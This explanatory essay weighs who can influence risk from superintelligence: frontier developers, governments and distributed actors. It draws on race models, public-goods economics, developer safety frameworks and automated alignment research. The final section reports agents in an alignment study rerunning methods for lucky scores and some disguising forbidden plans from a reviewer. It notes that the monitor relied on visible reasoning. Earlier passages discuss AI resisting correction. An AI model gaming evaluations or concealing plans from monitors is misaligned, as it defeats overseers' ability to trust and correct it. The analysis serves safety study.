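# Who can influence the risk from superintelligence: frontier developers, governments or distributed communities

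## What would it mean to influence superintelligence risk, and who might do so?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, from scientific research to planning and persuasion. No such system exists. The companies nearest to it are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some of their senior staff think superintelligence is close. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November 2026 titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". VOA reported that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

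On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, reprinted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers whatever US law already counts as artificial intelligence, which probably includes spam filters. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Researchers mean something much narrower by "superintelligence", and arguments about catastrophe use the researchers' meaning.

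### Routes to catastrophe

Loss of control is the route that gets the most attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The usual argument concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. If alignment is very hard, developers may build highly capable systems that pursue other aims, and such systems would have reason to gather power and resist correction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several versions of this argument, including the philosopher Leonard Dung's case that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

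Misuse is simpler: people deliberately use AI to do mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid.

A company or government with sole command of very capable systems could come to dominate everyone else, even if the systems did exactly what their operators wanted and no terrorist was involved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably cautions that such concentration of power is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

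Finally, people might lose influence gradually, as AI systems take over more and more economic, cultural and governmental decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and contrasts them with older ones in which AI systems suddenly seize control.

An actor with much influence over one of these routes may have very little over another. A perfect alignment method would not stop a government from using an obedient system against its own citizens.

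### Three positions

Some people hold that only the frontier developers can affect the risk, and that they do it through technical work. The best argument for this view is that a system's aims, abilities and refusals come out of its training, and only the people who run the training can change them directly. The same model can help a hacker, a propagandist and a weapons designer, so a safeguard in the model applies to all three, while a hospital that uses the model can protect little beyond itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about some of the gravest risks, and adds that users and deploying organisations would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms. The argument is stronger for superintelligence, because a system that could outwit anyone who tried to contain it would have to be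 made safe before it existed. A legislature can require developers to solve alignment, but the developers would still have to do the technical work.

Supporters of a global authority can accept nearly all of that. They want an international body, or a treaty with inspection and enforcement, that can bind every state and developer. They worry that a laboratory that knows how to build safely must still choose to, and that doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a developer that slows down bears the loss itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. National law can correct this within a country, but developers abroad will keep racing.

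Scott Kupor starts from the same premise but supports the opposite policy. He is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced in October 2026. He told CNBC that there is "no magical kill switch" because adversaries would continue to advance the technology if the United States slowed down (quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). But anyone who accepts his premise and also thinks the race could end in disaster will want a power that can restrain the adversaries too.

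The last position gives weight to distributed actors: professions, standards bodies, auditors, insurers, local communities and civil society (organised groups outside government and business, such as campaigns, churches, unions and charities). None of them builds frontier models or governs a state. In its strongest form, the position is based on how much developers and governments depend on other people, and doesn't require that a union could align a superintelligence. Laboratories need engineers, investors, customers and electricity, and a government that signs a treaty needs voters who will tolerate it and inspectors who know what to look for.

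*Who Can Say No?* (2026) lends this some support. It argues that frontier AI has "no single centre of control", and that laboratories, governments and militaries, large investors and deploying organisations each have a means of influence the others lack. This counts against the idea that one kind of actor has all the influence, but it does not fully establish the third position, because pension funds and corporate customers are very different from campaigners and town councils.

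### Ability, responsibility, authority and cause

These positions are claims about who can change the outcome. People often defend them with claims about who has a duty to act, who has the right to decide, or who caused the problem, but the answers to these four questions can differ.

A cloud company whose data centre hosts a dangerous AI system can switch the machines off. It did not train the system, so it may have played only a small part in causing the danger. People disagree about whether it has a duty to monitor what its customers run, and hardly anyone thinks it has the right to decide for everyone else how much risk from AI is acceptable. The people who live beside the data centre have a much better claim to a say in that decision, but they cannot switch the machines off.

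Technical arguments about influence most easily leave out who has the right to decide. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, claimed that right for national legislatures in a September 2026 speech to the UN Security Council. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said Americans' representatives would regulate on Americans' behalf, urged other countries to do the same for their own people, and rejected any global regulator. His principle works well for harms that stay within one country, but it gives no vote to a Kenyan or a Dane whom an American system might kill.

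*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control over AI systems, access to information and ability to respond. This is a sensible way to share out work, but if applied crudely it would reward ignorance, because a developer that chose not to test its model would have less information and so less responsibility.

Judging an actor's ability to influence risk requires knowing its counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what happens when it acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a laboratory holds back a dangerous model and a rival releases an equivalent one three months later. The laboratory had complete power over its own model, but its counterfactual influence was a delay of three months. That delay may still matter a lot if software companies use it to repair flaws that the model would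 have helped attackers exploit.

Kupor's remark about the kill switch is a claim about counterfactual influence, and it establishes less than he wants. If rivals would carry on regardless, an American slowdown would not stop the technology. It might still change when the most dangerous systems arrive, and in whose hands. (How separate efforts add up is a further matter, because for some dangers one careless developer can undo everyone else's care, and for others one good solution protects everybody.)

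### Who holds which lever

A lever is an action an actor can take that changes what developers build, how it is checked, or what happens afterwards. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, separates an actor's own levers from the pathways through which it can influence how other actors use theirs. The table includes both. Compute, in the first row, means the chips and processing that developers use to train and run models, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

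| Stage | What an actor can do | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying chips and money | Sell, ration or refuse compute, electricity and capital; delay or block a data centre | Chip makers, cloud companies, utilities and investors; states that license exports; planning authorities, and residents who press them |
| Training | Choose a model's size, data and objectives; work on alignment; guard the model against theft; stop a training run | Frontier developers and their staff; governments that attach legal conditions |
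| Testing | Look for dangerous abilities and behaviour; report what turns up; set the standard for a pass | Developers; outside auditors and researchers to whom developers give access; government testers; standards bodies |
| Release | Publish, restrict or withhold a model | Developers and their boards; governments with a legal power to forbid release |
| Use | Decide which tasks to hand over; keep a person who can overrule the system; decline to buy | Businesses, militaries and public services; professions; insurers; individual users |
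| Response to failure | Shut a system down; report, investigate and repair; sue or prosecute | Developers and cloud companies; governments and courts; insurers; operators of hospitals, grids and banks |

Training is the only stage that developers influence almost alone. At other stages they share that influence, although outside testers depend on developers for access unless a law grants it.

Actors may also have influence that they don't fully use. The US government restricts China's access to advanced chips but, as VOA notes, licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors. At the local level of the same stage, Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Such opposition could create a lot of pressure, but expressing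 it in a survey doesn't stop construction.

MeriTalk reports that Kupor has sketched an arrangement for testing and releasing AI systems in which independent auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify and enforce. This would involve auditors, companies and government at once. For systems already in use, *Who Can Say No?* proposes that deploying organisations name a person who can overrule the system and count how often that person does so.

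The levers for responding to failure look the least ready. In the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a bill that would make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the secretary of homeland security order a halt, according to Veja's *O que é a força-tarefa criada por Trump*, but it is not law. Governments will also struggle to respond to failures they do not hear about, and fewer than 30% of the countries assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* have reasonably stable arrangements for matters such as reporting incidents and near misses.

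### What 272 experts thought

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the fullest attempt to ask experts who should deal with AI risk. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, but each expert gave detailed ratings only for the risks they knew about.

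For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor on responsibility, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Responsibility had three components: obligation (how far the actor should lead efforts against the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). The experts also scored each actor's vulnerability from 1 to 5.

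General-purpose AI developers, the category that includes the frontier developers, received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all 24 risks. "Governance actors", a category for governments, regulators and standards bodies, received the same ratings on most risks. Affected stakeholders, meaning people whom AI affects whether or not they use it, got 2 to 3 on most risks, and AI users got 3 at most. Companies that supply compute, cloud services and data received comparatively low ratings. However, the written discussion describes deployers, infrastructure providers and users as having moderate to high responsibility across many risks, which is hard to reconcile with the maximum rating of 3 for users.

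The experts' ranking of actors by vulnerability nearly reverses their ranking by responsibility. Users and affected stakeholders scored 4 to 5 on nearly every risk, developers of both general-purpose and specialised systems typically 3 to 4, and infrastructure providers 2 on most. One participant wrote that affected stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Saeri and colleagues observe the same gap between vulnerability and responsibility in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients are exposed to harms that manufacturers and regulators work to prevent. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability law bridge the gap in those fields, but Saeri and colleagues judge that comparable mechanisms for AI are at an early stage or absent.

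This is good evidence of what informed people expect of developers and governments. It is much weaker evidence about who can influence the risk, because a single score covers who could act, who should act and who would be pivotal. Saeri and colleagues concede that they did not separate these. They also think disagreement over responsibility is largely a disagreement about values, which more data would not settle.

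The survey's severity ratings come closest to measuring influence. On average, the experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% with no new safeguards and 12% with pragmatic, cost-effective ones. They evidently think that action helps, but the second scenario had "organizations & governments" acting together, so the drop doesn't show whose action would reduce the risk.

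These results are the opinions of specialists, who may worry more than most people, about the five years to late 2030. The survey counted a million deaths or losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far short of human extinction, and superintelligence was not one of its 24 risks. Its choice of actors matters even more for the present dispute, because it had no category for a global authority, placed standards bodies with governments, and had no separate category for auditors, insurers, unions or campaigns. The low scores for affected stakeholders are therefore very weak evidence of what any of those could do.

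## How does the answer depend on the way the risk works?

Economists who study shared protection ask how separate efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the example of a walled city. In a cumulative problem, the strength of the city's single wall depends on everything the builders put into it, so each builder's work counts. In a weakest-link problem, the wall varies in height and attackers come over at the lowest point, so the least careful builder determines everyone's safety. In a best-shot problem, there are several walls and only the highest matters, so one good builder is enough. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared these cases in 1983. Much of the disagreement about who can influence the risk from superintelligence is about which of these cases it resembles.

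### Weakest-link, best-shot and cumulative problems

If any one developer can cause a catastrophe that kills people everywhere, caution at the other laboratories does not protect anyone from a careless one. Whoever can impose binding rules on all developers then has the most influence. The case for a global authority rests on this reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes an extreme version of this situation, in which some future technology lets even small groups devastate civilisation.

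But weakest-link problems don't always need an authority. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because the disease survives if a single country fails to eliminate it. The economist Scott Barrett reviews the case in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The World Health Organization led the effort without any power to force countries to take part, and it nearly failed. Eradication cost only about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have, and Barrett puts the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year. Incentives helped, because once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a great deal to gain by eliminating it too, since it could then stop vaccinating.

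The last developer to hold out from a safety agreement would be in the opposite position if it expected to overtake everyone who had slowed down. So the case for a global authority depends on developers having something to gain by defecting, as well as on the risk having a weakest-link structure. Varian's mathematics supports this. When all parties have the same costs and the same stake, voluntary effort in a weakest-link problem can reach the best level for the group, however many parties there are. When costs differ, the party with the highest costs sets the level for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member.

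Barrett also doubts that treaties suit weakest-link problems, because solving them requires every country to take part and any country may decline. This is a serious difficulty for an authority based on consent.

Courts could supply some of the missing pressure. Varian shows that in a weakest-link problem it isn't enough to make a party pay for every failure, because a neighbour who expects full compensation has no reason to take care himself. A negligence rule works better: only those who fall below a standard of due care have to pay. Somebody has to write that standard, so professions and standards bodies have a part to play even here. (None of this helps if the failure leaves no courts.)

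The frontier developers matter most if the risk is a best-shot problem, in which one good effort protects everyone. Barrett's example is polio. Researchers in the United States developed two vaccines, which doctors around the world use. The March of Dimes, a private charity, paid for the research on both, so people who do none of the laboratory work can have influence even in a best-shot problem.

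Finding an alignment method is a best-shot problem, because other laboratories could copy the method once one of them had found it. But they would also have to use it, and adoption would be a weakest-link problem if using it slowed them down. The leading laboratory would have much more influence if its system could protect people from everybody else's systems, for example by repairing the weaknesses those systems would exploit. Its system might also prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence, but the laboratory would then have become a global authority itself, without anyone's agreement.

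Distributed actors have more influence when a problem is cumulative. Greenhouse gas emissions add up, so cutting a tonne has the same effect anywhere. Some AI risks are similar. If people lose influence gradually because thousands of organisations hand over their decisions to AI, each organisation that keeps a decision in human hands reduces the risk slightly. Many actors then have influence, but they may not use it. In Varian's simplest model, only the party with the most to gain relative to its costs acts, and everyone else relies on it.

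Experiments suggest that people are less selfish than this when every contribution is indispensable. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. This is mildly encouraging, but these games offer no prize for finishing first, as a race to build superintelligence may.

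Institutions can also reduce free riding. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, contrasts two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol backed its limits on ozone-destroying chemicals with trade sanctions. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, which gave more than 150 others a reason to free-ride. Anomaly adds that ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. By the same reasoning, developers who made safe AI cheaper would make an agreement easier to enforce, so their influence can add to the authority's.

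Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments, modelled on climate change, in which players stopped investing in protection when the threshold for catastrophe was uncertain, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) identifies circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe they could avoid. This worry applies to AI because nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system.

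### Five developers with a 2% risk each

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%.

If one developer halves its risk, the total falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.98^4, which is about 8.7%. Even if that developer shut down altogether, the total would still be about 7.8%. If all five halve their risks, it falls to about 4.9%. No single company has much influence in this case, and a rule that made all five halve their risks would reduce the total by about five times as much as one company halving its own.

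The result changes if one developer is reckless. If that developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other four have a 2% chance each, the total risk is about 26%. Halving the risk at all four careful companies only lowers the total to 23%, while bringing the reckless company down to 2% lowers it to 9.6%. The most influential people are then those who can change that company's behaviour. They might be its government, investors or engineers, and they don't need worldwide power to do it.

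Now suppose the first successful system protects everyone from later ones. The other four developers then add no risk, so the total is the leader's 2%, and the leader can halve it alone.

This assumes that developers fail independently. If all five use the same method and it has a hidden flaw, they will tend to fail together, and the total risk could be as low as 2%. One company's extra care would then barely reduce the total risk while the other four still had the flaw. But a researcher who found and published the flaw would help all five, whoever employed her.

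### Building, escaping and irreversible harm

The same risk can be split into stages. Suppose the chance that someone builds a dangerous system is 50%. If someone does, the chance that it escapes control is 20%, and if it escapes, the chance that the harm becomes irreversible is 50%. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of irreversible harm.

Halving any one of the three numbers halves the total, so a government that prevents dangerous systems from being built, a laboratory that contains them and a power company that can survive an attack could all be equally influential. But if an escaped system always causes irreversible harm, the last number is 1 and the total is 10%. Outside defence then cannot reduce the risk, and the only options are to build fewer dangerous systems or contain them better. The main dispute about outside defence is whether the last number is close to 1 for a superintelligence.

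Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose half of the dangerous systems are strong, with a 0.35 chance of escape and a 0.9 chance of irreversible harm afterwards. The rest are weak, with chances of 0.05 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.5, but the total is now 8%, because the systems more likely to escape are also more likely to cause irreversible harm if they do. Perfect defence against the weak systems would reduce the total only to about 7.9%. Defenders who succeed against today's weaker systems may therefore learn very little about how much they can influence the catastrophic risk.

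Safeguards at the same stage raise a similar problem, because they may not fail independently. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but the second adds no protection against a trick that defeats both. Assigning more staff to a key operation can also make it less reliable, because each may leave the work to the others, as *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows. An outside audit could have the same effect in a laboratory if the staff left safety to the auditor.

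Mengesha argues that current safety policies put too much weight on prevention, since even precautions that are 99% reliable are unlikely to contain everything. Such a precaution has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent challenges. He wants laboratories, cloud companies and governments to file plans in advance for what they would do after a failure. This is good advice for failures that people can survive, but Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk, presumably because nobody may be left to carry out the plans.

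### The race to build first

So far each developer's risk has been a fixed number, but competition can raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this happens. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

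A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The maximum μ represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds a chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

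Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

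Nobody has measured μ or e for real laboratories, so these results show a pattern rather than forecast the risk. More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, as one would expect, but so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e (up to a maximum of 1). The leading team can therefore be completely safe if it knows it is far ahead, but it cuts corners if a rival is close behind.

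Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge, however, when skill matters little (low μ) and enmity (e) is low. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

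In this model, everyone's safety depends on how careful the winner is, but its rivals affect how careful it chooses to be, so people outside the leading laboratory also have influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups, merging projects, and directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a commitment by developers to share extreme profits, which would make losing the race less bad.

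The result about knowledge is awkward for supporters of transparency, because an auditor who revealed that the second-placed company was close behind could make the leader less careful. But companies that know nothing about one another can't check whether their rivals are keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust.

The model simplifies a great deal. All teams feel the same enmity towards one another, precautions always slow a team down, and each team chooses its level of safety once, without watching its rivals' progress. Only the winner can cause a disaster, which rules out the five separate risks of the earlier example. The model also leaves out governments and customers who might leave a developer whose product is unsafe, although actual competition includes both. Later models change some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019),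 developers work through many rounds, and those who ignore safety save money and move faster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research by any firm adds to a hazard that all firms share, and rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

Racing may not be in anyone's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that winning may be worth less than racers think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It therefore disputes the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country that loses a race that ends safely still receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so losing is tolerable when W is small.

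If racing is against each side's own interest, a global authority has much less to enforce, and people who can persuade officials gain influence. But officials may be hard to persuade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

### The unilateralist's curse

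In the race model, a team with no enmity values a rival's success as highly as its own, so it has no reason to cut corners. But friendly and well-meaning groups can still cause a disaster. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose several groups can each take some step alone, such as publishing the weights of a powerful model so that anyone can run it, and that the step would do more harm than good. Each group estimates the step's value honestly but with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The step then happens if even one group wrongly judges it beneficial, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic group rather than the typical one. If each of five groups has an independent 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9^5, or about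 41%. With twenty groups it is about 88%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which groups in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. The groups can share their evidence, vote, or leave the decision to someone else. A group that can do none of these can still consider why the others have held back, and treat their restraint as evidence that its own estimate is too high.

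This is a reason to decide collectively, but that doesn't require a global authority, because groups that mean well may only need a trusted place to compare evidence. An outside evaluator who worked with several laboratories could provide one. But groups that don't mean well would ignore the evaluator's advice. Vetoes create the opposite problem. If any one of twenty reviewers can block a project, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and good projects may never happen.

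### Polycentric governance

The political economist Elinor Ostrom made the best-known argument that people can protect a shared resource without a single authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter.

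The communities that lasted tended to have clear membership and rules that suited local conditions. Members had a say in changing the rules, somebody watched for cheating, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Larger systems combined many such groups in layers. Ostrom called such systems polycentric, meaning that they have several partly independent governing centres, each with its own powers. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued that cities, regions and companies shouldn't wait for a global treaty, because smaller efforts bring local benefits, build trust and let people find out what works.

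*Who Can Say No?* offers some support for starting small. It coded fifty older safeguards, from football referees to automatic halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But the sample includes only safeguards that grew, so it leaves out small beginnings that came to nothing. People also had time to improve the safeguards that succeeded, because the world survived in the meantime.

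Ostrom's conditions fit frontier AI only in part. It helps that there are few frontier developers and they know one another. Monitoring is harder than on a shared pasture, where a herder can count his neighbour's cows, because a company can't easily see what a rival is training. Small first penalties are the biggest problem. They make sense when a first offence does limited damage, as an extra cow does to a pasture. If a single defection could kill everyone, there might be no chance to punish a second one more severely. Learning by experience fails for the same reason. Mengesha similarly argues that greater severity and shorter response times make it undesirable or infeasible for institutions to learn as they go.

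This is a strong objection to relying on polycentric governance once a dangerous system exists. It is weaker before then, because the developer still depends on suppliers and staff who can refuse to help. Even if a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, it may take only one effective refusal to stop that developer. If three suppliers each have an independent 50% chance of stopping a reckless project, it has a one-in-eight chance of getting past all of them. If all three rely on the developer's own account of the project's safety, their decisions are no longer independent, and that chance may rise to one in two. Refusals also achieve little if the developer can find another supplier, perhaps in another country.

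## Can frontier developers make superintelligence safe by technical work alone?

A supplier who refuses to help can stop a dangerous project but can't make it safe. Some people conclude that the work that really counts happens inside the frontier developers. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whether a superintelligence is dangerous depends on how its developer trains it.
2. Only the developer has the models, compute and staff to find out what goes wrong in training and correct it.
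3. People outside learn about a new model too late, or know too little about it, to do this instead.
4. So anyone who wants to reduce the risk should do technical work at a frontier developer, or direct it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends something close to the first claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of disaster from building AI aren't fixed. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. But he says the risks also depend on "the societies that govern it", so he doesn't accept the whole argument. The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in the second claim.

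### The first project to succeed

Nick Bostrom gave the older version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. An AI system that improved itself might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before any rival caught up. Its aims would then shape everything that followed, and nobody would get a second attempt. If this is right, the few people who set the first system's aims have almost all the influence.

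Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who recently left a job in AI safety, argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because no new model will gain a decisive advantage. His reasons are that models need so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his view, and also that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, still fears that there won't be enough time to learn from failures.

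Garriga-Alonso's reasoning makes alignment look easier, but it weakens the case that developers can make superintelligence safe by technical work alone. If no model gains a decisive advantage, a careful developer will have careless rivals, who may not adopt its safety methods. Gradual progress also gives legislators and auditors time to act.

However, progress may not stay gradual. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If this goes far enough, Bostrom's version becomes more plausible again.

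### Safety frameworks

Developers today expect a series of models rather than a single decisive one. They plan to study each model and add safeguards as abilities grow. Most of this planning relies on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or a halt.

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) limited the development and deployment of models according to their risk, and created a Safety Advisory Group to oversee these decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also requires extra safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds. Such frameworks could give technical staff a lot of influence, because a bad test result is supposed to change what the company does next.

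But the companies write the frameworks and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

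Both companies therefore made their caution depend partly on what their rivals do, much as the race model predicts. A law can make some commitments harder to drop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act and uses compute thresholds set in law, which OpenAI presumably can't relax just because a competitor has been careless.

### AI systems that do alignment research

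Thresholds only help if somebody knows what safeguards to add. For a superintelligence, people may be unable to tell whether a safeguard works, because they may not understand what the system is doing.

In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that existing alignment methods rely on human supervision and would not scale to superintelligence. They aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" instead. The team later collapsed, and Leike now works at Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he thinks it would be "much easier" to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that they trust to do it, than to align a superintelligence directly. In September 2026, OpenAI described a similar aim, with automated researchers working under human supervision to make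 each generation of AI safer than the last.

Anthropic has tested parts of this plan. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards). For each failure, they took a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that showed it and set five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to work on the problem in parallel.

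Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, whose questions the agents never saw, and posted the score for all five agents to read. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving.

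The score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour, used benchmark data, or clearly damaged the small model's other abilities.

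The agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

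This comparison is less impressive than it looks. The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, whereas each of the agents' results is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct contest. In Anthropic's summary, the agents also closed 85% of the gap on deception, against 20% for people, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

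The summary also claims that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but in the full report, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues' check could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents reran the same method to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a reported result. Anthropic warns that the monitor worked partly because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, and future models may not.

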